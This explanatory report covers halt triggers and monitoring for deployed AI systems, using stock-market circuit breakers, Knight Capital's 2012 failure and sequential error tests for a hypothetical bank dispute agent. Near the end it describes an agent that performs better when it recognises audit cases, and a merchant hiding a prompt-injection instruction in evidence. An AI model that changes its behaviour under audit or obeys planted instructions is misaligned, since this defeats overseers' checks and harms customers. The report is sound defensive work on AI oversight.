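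*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a range of responses for developers of frontier models. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove some of its features, prohibit certain uses or shut it down. The developer can combine these, for example by cutting off most customers while keeping the model available to emergency services. A deployer has similar options. The table uses illustrative figures to show how a bank might set triggers for an AI agent that answers customers' questions, refunds fees and moves money between accounts.

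| Response | Possible trigger | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the system | Refunds in one hour reach twice the usual amount | Staff can explain the increase |
| Require human approval | Staff find errors in 1% of a sample of refunds | Fewer than 0.5% of the agent's proposed refunds are wrong for two weeks |
| Remove one function | The agent moves money to an account the customer did not choose | The bank has found the cause and tested a repair |
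| Roll back | Errors rise soon after an update | The new version handles the failed cases correctly |
| Suspend | Several functions fail, or nobody can find the cause | The repaired agent passes a trial with a few customers |
| Withdraw | A serious fault returns after a repair | None; the bank must approve any replacement as a new system |

Each response needs its own threshold because a false alarm does more harm with some responses than with others. A temporary cap on refunds inconveniences few people, so the bank can impose it on weak evidence. Suspending the agent sends every customer to the call centre, so the bank should require stronger evidence or greater harm before doing so. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a developer that shuts down a model can break other companies' products, and that in some industries this could lead to deaths.

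The thresholds also depend on how fast the harm is growing. Google suggests alerting an engineer immediately if a service uses 2% of its monthly error budget in an hour, but leaving the problem for the next working day if it uses 10% over three days. A bank should not have to try the milder responses first when a fault does harm as quickly as Knight's did. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers for rapid failures, but they also want people to be able to act on their own judgement in case the monitoring misses something or the decision needs careful thought.

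A partial stop is possible only if the firm can tell which part of the system is causing the harm. *Kill functionality*, a UK rule on automated trading, requires an investment firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. The firm can then stop one algorithm and leave the others running. Trading venues must have similar control over their members. Under the FCA's *Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, they limit how many orders each member sends per second and can suspend one member without closing the market. Knight's staff could not isolate the problem so easily, because the account with the unwanted trades also held positions from other sources.

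Rollback has a different weakness. The earlier version may have the same fault, as it would at Shelby's lender, or may rely on the same corrupted data. If the bank's agent is making mistakes because someone has corrupted the customer records, last month's version will make them too. The Industry Working Group warns that systems designed to copy data to a backup site can also copy corrupted data there.

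The conditions for restarting a system need as much care as the triggers for halting it. A low error rate is useless as a condition for ending a suspension, because a system that is off makes no errors whether or not anyone has repaired it. The bank has to test the agent another way, such as by running it on past cases or with a few customers. If the bank requires human approval for refunds instead of suspending the agent, evidence is easier to collect, because the agent keeps proposing refunds and staff can count how many are wrong.

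The bank also has to decide who can approve a restart. When a US reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and cannot restart it until the nuclear regulator agrees. If equipment only falls below its minimum performance, the operator can follow a remedy that the reactor's specifications already permit until the equipment meets the standard again. A bank might similarly let the team that runs the agent lift a cap on refunds, but require approval from outside the team to end a suspension. O'Brien and colleagues include a stricter option, in which a developer cannot redeploy a model until it passes an independent review. But outside approval takes time, and a bank without a working fallback may be tempted to restart early to stay within its impact tolerance.

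## What have automatic halts in financial markets achieved?

Stock exchanges have the longest record of stopping a running system at a threshold set in advance. Since 1988, US exchanges have had a rule that stops all share trading when prices fall far enough in a day, and most other large markets now have a similar rule. These halts, called circuit breakers, have generally stopped trading when they were supposed to. Economists still disagree about whether they calm a panic or make it start sooner.

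Circuit breakers protect a market from its traders' reactions, but trading firms also need to protect the market from their own software. Knight Capital failed to do so in 2012, and its case is the closer parallel to a deployer with a faulty AI system.

### The US circuit breakers

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. The presidential task force that investigated the crash argued that a market under enough strain stops anyway, through chaos and system failure, so it is better to plan the stop. The exchanges agreed to halt trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400.

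They then spent more than twenty years adjusting the numbers, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). A 250-point fall was 12% of the Dow in 1988, but that percentage shrank as the index rose. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but when the market reached the first of them on 27 October 1997, the Dow was down only 4.54%. It had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed after half an hour, but the Dow dropped another 200 points and reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, found little evidence that the market had needed to stop.

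In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. These were too high to halt trading in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when some shares traded at one cent and the Dow fell about 9% before rebounding within minutes. The current rules, which the SEC approved in 2012, measure the fall in the broader S&P 500 from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
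|---|---|---|
| 7% | All trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | All trading stops for another 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day.

### March 2020

The exchanges first used these thresholds as COVID-19 spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, reaching that threshold one second after the market opened on 16 March. Each time, the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. Nobody had to judge whether to stop, because a central data system receives the index every second, compares it with thresholds it calculated that morning, and orders a halt when the index reaches one.

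Futures trading stopped more slowly because CME, the exchange where S&P 500 futures trade, learned of each breach on a conference call and halted its contracts by hand. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during those delays.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Price quotes became less volatile after trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes after each halt ended. However, the group consisted of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so its members were assessing their own system. They also could not observe how prices would have moved without a halt.

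Other research on the same four days is mixed but mostly favourable. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices swung more and trading became more expensive immediately after the market reopened, but that investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts.

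Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* quotes Chen as seeing "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold. Chen's view is compatible with the exchanges' findings, since a halt can work perfectly and do no harm even when it isn't needed. The four halts are good evidence that an automatic trigger can stop a very large system on time, but much weaker evidence that 7% was the right threshold.

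### The magnet effect

A trader who expects a halt may sell before it begins. If enough traders do this, prices fall faster and the halt becomes more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) shows in theory how a circuit breaker could make price swings larger by causing people to trade earlier.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors can't sell their shares during a halt, whatever news arrives, so holding shares becomes riskier as a halt approaches. Some investors sell, and the price has to drop far enough to attract buyers who will accept the risk. The drop brings the threshold closer, which gives the remaining investors more reason to sell. Prices therefore become more volatile near the threshold, and the chance of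 reaching it rises at an accelerating rate.

One study tested how markets behave near a circuit breaker's threshold, using trading records for S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely, as the study's model predicts. But a market that has already dropped 6% would probably be volatile under any rules, and the US had circuit breakers throughout those years, so the data include no period without them for comparison. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the volatility the circuit breakers caused.

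China provides the best-known suspected case. In January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, and the authorities withdrew the rule that week. After the 5% pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day. A subcommittee advising the SEC later cited evidence that selling had intensified as the fall neared 7%, because traders wanted to finish before the market closed.

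The US had a similar problem in 1997, when its two thresholds were also close together and the second also ended trading for the day. The MWCB Working Group says this design may have added to the selling after the first halt. Chen adds that Chinese share prices normally swing more than American ones, so China should have set wider thresholds than the US, but it set narrower ones. Still, the Chinese market had been turbulent since the previous summer, and four days of trading are too few to separate the effect of the rule from that of bad news.

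Several studies have looked for the magnet effect elsewhere and not found it. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers in Times of High-Frequency Trading?* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading became slower and less aggressive as prices approached the trigger. The World Federation of Exchanges likewise found that traders held back just before the March 2020 halts. However, the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices fell faster on those days as the decline neared 7%.

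The MWCB Working Group rejected the magnet effect for the 7% and 13% thresholds, partly because the S&P 500 kept falling after each halt, to between 8% and 12% below the previous close. That argument is weak because the magnet effect concerns selling before a halt, and the 7% halt could not happen twice in one day. Better evidence comes from 11 March 2020, when the index fell just over 6% without reaching the 7% threshold.

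The length of the halt may explain some of the disagreement. Traders risk little if they cannot sell for a few minutes, so they have much less reason to rush to sell before a short halt than before one that lasts until the next day. In the US in 1997 and in China, the next threshold would have closed the market for the day. In the US, a 20% fall now does this, and the market has not come near that since the current rules began.

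Short halts can cause other problems. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) found that pauses in individual US shares helped traders to settle on a price but increased volatility. The benefit also depends on why people are trading. Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023) quotes an earlier summary of work by Chen and colleagues, in which a circuit breaker tends to leave investors worse off overall if they are mainly trading to share risk, and better off if they are mainly speculating irrationally.

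### Too many halts

South Korea has two levels of automatic halt. If futures on its main share index, the KOSPI, move 5% and stay there for a minute, a "sidecar" suspends some computer-driven orders for five minutes. If the index itself falls 8%, all trading stops for 20 minutes. A 15% fall triggers a second halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

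These halts became routine in 2026. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports 49 KOSPI sidecars by late September, compared with 26 in 2008 during the global financial crisis. On 6 November, the Korea Exchange triggered its tenth circuit breaker of the year (*Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, The Korea Times, 2026). By comparison, the S&P 500 fell at least 7% within a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021.

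The sidecar, the milder halt, often failed to prevent the stronger circuit breaker. On 28 and 29 July, prices kept falling after a sidecar until the circuit breaker stopped the market. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports critics' concerns that orders pile up during the five-minute pause and then flood in, and that investors rush to trade as the threshold approaches. Others replied that share prices had risen too far and were bound to fall, in which case the pause would have changed little.

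The sidecar rules date from 2001, when computers did far less of the trading. Im also points out that the trigger cannot distinguish real disruption from a brief mismatch between futures and share prices, or from one large trade. The US scrapped its sidecars in 1999 after the SEC found that halts could make it harder for the market to find the right price. Hong Kong uses a gentler measure. After a sharp move in a major share, trading continues within a limited price range for five minutes.

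Chen advises looking for direct signs that trading has become disorderly rather than relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reaches a similar conclusion in theory, finding that a halt triggered by volatility produces a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by a price level.

### Knight Capital

Market-wide circuit breakers would have been little use against Knight Capital's order router, because it was buying some shares and selling others. The router divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Until 2003, it used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

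In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. The code reused a flag (a setting attached to an order) that had previously switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring such a check.

When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag triggered Power Peg, which could no longer count executed shares and so kept trading. The SEC found that 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of these stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

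Staff could have detected the fault before it cost anything. The automated emails they overlooked began at 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened. They mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Senior staff also saw large positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool did not issue alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures were wrong.

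Knight therefore seems to have spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do after it had detected the problem. People knew something was wrong and tried to find the cause while the router was still connected to the market. Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, and the SEC concluded that these staff needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market".

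One attempted repair made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because they suspected the most recent change. Those servers then also read the flag the old way and began running Power Peg, so the rollback spread the fault from one server to all eight. Disconnecting the router first would have stopped the losses whatever the cause, and staff could then have investigated without time pressure.

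One of Knight's trading groups already had software that automatically shut down certain strategies when they lost too much money, but nobody had applied the idea to the router. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send mistaken orders.

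### Limits on orders and kill functions

The rule that Knight broke had been in force for about a year. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to US exchanges. A broker must have controls that:

- block orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- block orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or number, or because they duplicate earlier ones.

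The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate less than five months before the failure. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A test built around a severe but plausible scenario would have required them to consider this.

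Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The law firm WilmerHale took the case as a warning to other brokers. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* recommends that firms' controls include the ability to halt a system when the system itself behaves aberrantly.

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, is more explicit about stopping trading. Software must check each order against limits on price, value and volume before it leaves the firm, and the firm must cap the number of messages it sends to an exchange. The firm must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat without human intervention. At that limit, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm must also have a kill function to cancel its orders, as under the UK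 rule on automated trading.

The US and EU rules both require a firm to set its own numerical limits and connect them to the software that sends orders. Knight had a $2 million position limit but had failed to connect it to that software.

### What carries over to AI

Limits on actions are the easiest to apply to AI systems, because a firm can count actions before it knows whether they did any harm. The SEC suggested that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Since 212 orders went in and millions came out, even a very high limit would have stopped the router early. A bank whose AI agent refunds fees could similarly compare refunds with customer requests. This would detect an agent that pays one customer 500 times, but it would miss an agent that pays one refund each to 500 customers who asked for them but were not owed them.

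Exchanges also test their halts, which may be why the circuit breakers worked in 2020 after 22 years without use. The central data systems run four tests a year, and the MWCB Working Group recommended that the most important trading firms take part in at least one, including sending orders after the restart. A deployer could similarly test halting its AI system and switching to its fallback. CME's one-minute delay suggests that the test should include every connected system, especially any that depend on a phone call.

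People may change their behaviour as an AI halt trigger approaches, as traders do near a circuit breaker, but they may try to delay the halt rather than hasten it. A lender's staff may decide which of its model's approvals count as wrong, whereas traders can't change how the S&P 500 is calculated. If a wrong-approval rate above 3% means taking the model offline and reviewing every application by hand, staff have a reason to classify doubtful cases as correct when the rate reaches 2.9%. The lender could reduce this temptation by having another team classify the cases.

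A fixed pause is less useful for AI than for markets. Trading can resume after 15 minutes because traders have had time to think and may now want to buy. A faulty credit model that restarts after 15 minutes will make the same mistakes. The EU rule, which requires a person to turn the system back on, is a better precedent, provided that person has evidence of a repair.

The greatest difference between financial markets and AI systems is in what can be measured. A share index is a single public number that updates every second, and everyone can agree when it has fallen 7%. Most harm from AI has no such measure. Shelby's lender may wait months to learn which borrowers fail to repay, and a company whose chatbot gives bad medical advice may never hear what happened to the people who followed it. Even with a share index, exchanges have struggled to tell a panic from a justified fall in prices,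 and have had to change their thresholds several times. A deployer usually has to measure a substitute for the harm itself, and will have far fewer past incidents to help it judge whether it chose a good one.

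## How can a halt trigger be set for an AI system with a defined task?

A halt trigger is easiest to set for an AI system with a defined task, because people can check whether the system did the task correctly. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent, built on an outside supplier's model, to decide 50,000 disputed card payments a day. A customer reports a payment they did not make, or goods that never arrived, and the agent reads the evidence and either refunds the money or refuses. These figures are illustrative, but a real bank could make the same calculations with its own.

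### The errors and the limits

The important business service is deciding card disputes, and its main users are cardholders. The bank needs a definition of a serious error that any two members of staff would apply the same way, so it counts an error as serious if the agent refuses a valid claim of £500 or more. About 2,000 of the day's claims are that large.

Some events are bad enough that the bank should halt its agent after just one. Google's *Embracing Risk* compares a contacts application that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. Google would take the second application offline while engineers investigate. For the bank, a similar trigger could be the agent revealing one customer's details to another.

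The bank chooses two rates for serious errors. It accepts 2 per 100,000 cases, or one a day, and considers 6 per 100,000, or three a day, unacceptable. These rates should depend on how well the fallback does the same work. If the fallback makes 8 serious errors per 100,000 cases, stopping an agent that makes 6 would harm more customers than letting it run.

The fallback also costs money. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) shows that if only failures are counted and the cost of the fallback is left out, stopping a system that has become worse than its fallback will always look like the better choice. In one of the paper's simulations, switching to the fallback cut failures from 220 to 41, but was the worse choice overall if each fallback task cost more than about a fifth as much as a failure.

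The bank sets its harm limit at ten serious errors in one incident, counted from when the agent begins to fail. It doesn't use a running total because even a sound agent makes ten such errors in ten days. The bank sets its impact tolerance at two days without decisions, since some customers cannot pay their rent until they get their money back.

The bank's fallback is an older program that provisionally refunds claims under £500, plus staff who decide the rest. At 20 minutes per claim, 2,000 large claims would occupy about 95 people a day, so the bank has to be able to call on that many trained people within two days.

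### Error budgets

Software engineers already use error budgets to decide how much failure to accept. If a service's objective is 99.9% successful requests, and it receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors. At Google, developers can release new versions as long as some of the budget remains. This settles a standing argument between developers, who want to release often, and reliability engineers, who prefer fewer changes.

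Under the *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), if a service has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its objective again. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review. Disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer.

This policy stops releases but leaves the service running. That makes sense for Google, where changes cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Thurgood. It would protect the bank's customers less well, because fraudsters can invent a new trick even if the agent hasn't changed. Another drawback, according to Google Cloud (2018), is that if developers keep working during a release freeze, the unreleased changes build up and almost inevitably cause a series of broken releases afterwards.

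The bank could set an objective of no more than 3 serious errors per 100,000 cases, which gives it a budget of 42 errors every four weeks. A sound agent would make about 28. The bank needs that margin because the number of errors varies by chance, and a sound agent would exceed a budget of 28 in nearly half of all four-week periods. Google Cloud allows a similar margin in an example where normal errors use half the budget.

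At the unacceptable rate, the agent would take two weeks to use up its budget of 42 errors, which is far too slow to enforce a harm limit of ten. The budget is more useful for tracking repeated incidents that each stay within the harm limit.

Some recent proposals adapt error budgets to AI. *The CASE Framework* (2026) would give an agent more autonomy while its budget is healthy and send more of its decisions to people as the budget runs down. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) weights failures by severity and sorts each use of AI into four bands, from healthy to breached. Its definitions put a system that has used 50% of its budget in the "ELEVATED" band, but its worked example labels a credit-decision system at 50% "WARNING", the more serious band, so a firm that copied both the definitions and the example would have two different responses to the same number.

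### A sequential test

If the bank counted errors only once a month, an agent that started failing on the first day could continue for weeks. In a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the bank reassesses the evidence after every case and acts as soon as that evidence is strong enough. Testing this way also saves effort. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's test to check whether an AI agent still completes 90% of its tasks. For a sound agent, the test needs about 52 trials on average, compared with 109 for a fixed-size test.

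The bank calculates a score from the number of serious errors, *k*, and the number of cases in hundreds of thousands, *t*:

**score = k ln(6/2) − (6 − 2)t**

The score is the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the agent's record at the unacceptable rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. Each serious error adds 1.10 to the score, and each day of 50,000 cases subtracts 2.

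The bank halts the agent when the score reaches ln((1 − b)/a), where *a* is the chance of halting an agent at the acceptable error rate and *b* is the chance of clearing one at the unacceptable rate. If the bank chooses 0.01 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*, the boundary is ln 90, or 4.50. After two days, a sound agent has typically made two serious errors and scores −1.80. Seven errors by then would give a score of 3.69, and an eighth would raise it to 4.79 and halt the agent. If the score instead falls to the lower boundary, ln(b/(1 − a)) or −2.29, the bank clears the agent and ends the test.

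Wald's approximation estimates the test's average length by dividing the average final score by the average rise per case. At the unacceptable error rate, the score rises by an average of 6 × 1.10 − 4, or about 2.59, per 100,000 cases. Nine tests in ten end at 4.50 and the other at −2.29, so the average final score is 3.82. The test therefore takes an average of about 147,000 cases, or about three days, during which about nine serious errors occur.

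The test detects a fault after an average of nine errors, one below the harm limit of ten. At three errors a day, the bank then has about eight hours to decide and shut the agent down, so it should probably make this halt automatic. Some faults will cause more than ten errors before the test detects them, so a board that wants the limit to hold nearly every time needs an earlier trigger.

### A year of monitoring

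The 1% chance of a false alarm applies to a single run of the test. A run with a sound agent lasts about 123,000 cases on average, or two and a half days, so a bank that starts a new run whenever one ends will complete almost 150 runs in a year. Over those runs, it has about a 77% chance of halting a sound agent at least once.

Never resetting the score would be worse, because a sound agent's score keeps falling and would be around −329 after a year. If the agent then deteriorated to the unacceptable rate, the score would take more than eight months to climb back to the boundary, and the agent would make over 700 serious errors in that time.

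A cumulative-sum chart solves this by never letting the score fall below zero. After a year of good work the score is still close to zero, so a new fault pushes it to the threshold about as quickly as it would in a new test. The chart has no fixed end, so the bank judges it by its average run length, which *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) defines as the expected time until the chart signals. With a threshold of 4.50, the chart would stop a sound agent about once every 137 days. It would catch an agent with the unacceptable error rate after about 151,000 cases and, again, nine serious errors.

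If the bank finds a false halt every four or five months too disruptive, it can raise the threshold by 1.10, the value of one error. False halts then happen about once every 14 months, but a failing agent makes two or three additional serious errors before it stops.

Smaller faults take longer to detect. An agent that deteriorated only to 3 serious errors per 100,000 cases would run for about 22 days before the fault was detected. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) found the same weakness in simulated patient records, where charts with a 5% chance of a false signal over five years were only moderately successful at detecting small changes. In deVadoss's simulations, a related alarm caught every jump in the failure rate from 2% to 20%, after an average of 55 cases. When the rate rose only to 8%, the alarm sounded in 45% of runs, after about 490 cases.

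Some evidence also comes from AI agents. *CURA* (2026) adds up warning signs after each step a computer-using agent takes and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught only 28% of failing runs and flagged 2.4% of successful ones. With a 20% limit, it caught 61% of failing runs and flagged 16% of successful ones. These false-alarm figures come from the same runs used to set the thresholds, so new tasks could produce more false alarms. *E-valuator* (2025) and *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) describe similar alarms that a firm can check after every step without exceeding its chosen false-alarm rate. Any of these alarms might help the bank interrupt one bad decision, but the bank would still need the chart to learn that the agent had become worse overall.

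### A harm limit of five

If the board lowers the harm limit from ten serious errors to five, a threshold of 4.50 is too high. Even four errors in quick succession raise the score only to 4.39, so the trigger cannot halt the system before the fifth error.

Giving the agent fewer cases would not reduce the number of serious errors it makes before the chart signals, because the chart needs a certain number of errors however slowly they arrive. With a fifth of the cases, a failing agent makes three serious errors every five days instead of every day, but the chart takes 15 days to signal instead of three, so the agent still makes nine errors first. A smaller share of cases does limit the damage from faults that staff notice within minutes.

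The bank could lower the threshold to 2.20, which would stop a failing agent after about four serious errors. But it would also stop a sound agent every 11 or 12 days, and the bank would have to call in its 95 people each time.

The bank would do better to keep the halt at 4.50 and add a milder response at 2.20. When the score reaches 2.20, staff start checking every refusal of a claim for £500 or more before it goes out. This takes about 30 people if the agent refuses 600 such claims a day. They catch most further errors before customers are harmed, and because those errors still count towards the score, the bank keeps gathering evidence on whether to halt the agent. A failing agent then harms about four customers on average, and false alarms lead to a few days of checking instead of a shutdown.

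### Errors discovered late

These calculations assume that the bank learns of each serious error on the day it happens. In practice, it might find out only when the customer complains and somebody overturns the refusal. If this takes 20 days, a failing agent makes 60 serious errors before any of them appear on the chart, and nearly 70 before the chart triggers a halt.

If a new agent has no known errors, Wald's test would clear it after about 57,000 cases, little more than a day after launch and long before most complaints arrive. To prevent this, the bank should add each case to the test only after allowing enough time to discover an error. Hospitals have the same problem, since a patient may die weeks after an operation. A chart in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) follows each simulated surgical patient for 30 days.

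Waiting makes the count accurate but doesn't help customers in the meantime. The bank could have 30 people recheck all 600 large refusals every day, but if it can keep them on that work permanently, they may as well check the refusals before they go out. Rechecking one in five would take fewer people but find only a fifth of the serious errors. The test would then take five times as long, and a failing agent would make about 44 serious errors in that time.

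The best solution is probably to monitor more common errors. Suppose staff audit 500 random decisions of every size each day and normally find that 1% are wrong. If the fault that causes serious errors also raises the overall error rate to 3%, a sequential test with the same error probabilities needs about 290 audited cases. The bank would detect the fault within a day, after about two serious errors. This works only if common and serious errors rise together, which the bank can check against earlier faults if it has had any.

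*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) proposes an alarm that detects rising error rates without access to the right answers. This method would suit the bank, but it needs adjustments to be sensitive enough. deVadoss's simulations left out delayed feedback, so they may make alarms look faster than they would be for card disputes.

### Choosing indicators

An overall error rate can hide a group of customers whom the agent treats badly. deVadoss considers a system that should fail in fewer than 5% of cases. It fails in 2% of cases for most people but in 15% for a group that makes up 1% of the population. This system would pass an audit of 400 random cases about 85% of the time, because the audit would include only about four people from the group. The bank could keep a separate chart for each type of claim or customer, but every chart adds false alarms. With ten charts that each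 stop a sound agent every 137 days, the bank would have a false halt about every two weeks.

The bank also needs a way to learn about failures it didn't think to measure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Complaints should therefore reach the team that watches the agent, even if they don't fit the definition of a serious error. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem to make monitoring sensitive without producing so many alerts that staff stop paying attention.

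People can manipulate most indicators once a halt depends on them. The simplest way to avoid wrongly refusing large claims is to approve them all, including the fraudulent ones. Engineers under pressure to reduce serious errors might adjust the agent to approve more large claims without intending any harm. The bank should therefore also track the share of large claims the agent refunds and the amount the bank loses to fraud. Managers could also lower the agent's error rate by sending the hardest disputes to staff instead of improving the agent.

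The agent may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. deVadoss calculates that a system that fails in 6% of cases, when the limit is 5%, would pass an audit of 400 cases 74% of the time if it recognised every audit case and made 60% fewer errors on them. The pass rate drops to 0.2% if the auditor selects real cases at random and keeps the selection secret until the system has decided them. The bank can do this fairly easily by choosing which decisions to audit only after the agent has made them.

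### Staged release and silent updates

When the bank improves its agent, it can release the new version in stages, starting with a small share of cases, as with the payments model earlier. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes comparing the new version's error rate with that of the old version, which handles the remaining cases. If the new version's rate is too much higher, engineers pause the release and roll it back. Google recommends testing one change at a time and comparing the versions on no more than about a dozen metrics. It also advises against comparing performance before and after a full release, because something else may have changed in between.

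If the bank's new version received 5% of disputes, it would decide 2,500 a day and take about two months to reach the 147,000 cases needed to test for serious errors. The bank should therefore compare the two versions on more common outcomes, such as the share of claims refused and the errors found in audits. It should assign disputes to the versions at random, so that neither receives easier cases.

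*AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger et al., 2026) draws on workshops with Swedish companies and public agencies to propose thresholds that a system must meet at each stage, from trial to full release. It treats these thresholds as provisional because only real use shows whether a system is valuable. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes similar thresholds for deciding whether a firm advances a new version or rolls it back, but nobody has yet carried out its plan for evaluating them.

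Staged release protects the bank only from changes it knows about, but its supplier can update the underlying model without telling anyone. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine model suppliers and found that five documented a way for customers to stay on a chosen version. None published enough information for an outsider to confirm which version was running. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times without changing the name. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that a change in a system's abilities, behaviour or components should trigger disclosure or a new evaluation.

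A bank can look for such changes itself. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities they gave for the next word or word fragment. They checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year per service. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of additional training. It works only with services that reveal these probabilities, as 23% of those reachable on one large platform did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests a low-cost method for customers with no special access to the model.

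These methods detect that something changed, but not whether the agent became worse. A harmless change to the supplier's hardware could set off the alarm, so the bank should not halt the agent because of an alarm alone. It could instead rerun the agent on several thousand past disputes and compare the results, with staff approving large refusals until the comparison is done.

### Stopping the agent

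The bank then writes down its triggers and who acts on them, including at night and at weekends.

| Trigger | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reveals one customer's details to another | Stop the agent | Anyone on the disputes team |
| The score reaches 2.20 | Staff approve large refusals before they go out | Duty manager |
| The score reaches 4.50 | Stop the agent and start the fallback | Automatic |
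| The agent refuses more than ten large claims against one merchant in an hour | Hold further refusals for that merchant | Automatic |
| No audit results arrive for a day | Staff approve large refusals | Duty manager |
| The supplier's model appears to have changed | Rerun past disputes; staff approve large refusals | Duty manager |
| Serious errors exceed 42 in four weeks | Stop all changes except repairs | Head of disputes |

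The duty manager should also be able to stop the agent on their own judgement.

Severe but plausible scenarios can show which triggers are missing. In one, a dishonest merchant submits evidence containing a hidden instruction to refuse the customer's claim. This is a prompt injection, one of the AI failures that Shelby says a limit on downtime would miss. If 40 customers dispute large payments to this merchant in one morning, the agent could make 40 serious errors before anyone audits a decision. The limit on refusals per merchant would hold most of these refusals, because it applies whether or not anyone knows they are wrong.

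Fraudsters might instead find wording that gets the agent to pay, and submit 20,000 false claims overnight. None of these payments would meet the bank's definition of a serious error, so the chart would stay at zero. The table has no trigger for this, so the bank would need to add one based on the total refunded in an hour.

The bank should also include a scenario it may fail. Suppose the supplier withdraws the model just after Christmas, when disputes have risen to 80,000 a day and many staff are on holiday. The fallback would then need about 150 people instead of 95. If the bank cannot find them within two days, it will exceed its impact tolerance, and the board needs to know about this risk in advance.

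To test the shutdown, the bank can stop the agent on a quiet day and measure how long the last decision takes to go out. Refusals that the agent has made but not yet sent are easy to overlook. The staff and the older program should then handle real disputes for long enough to show that they can keep up.

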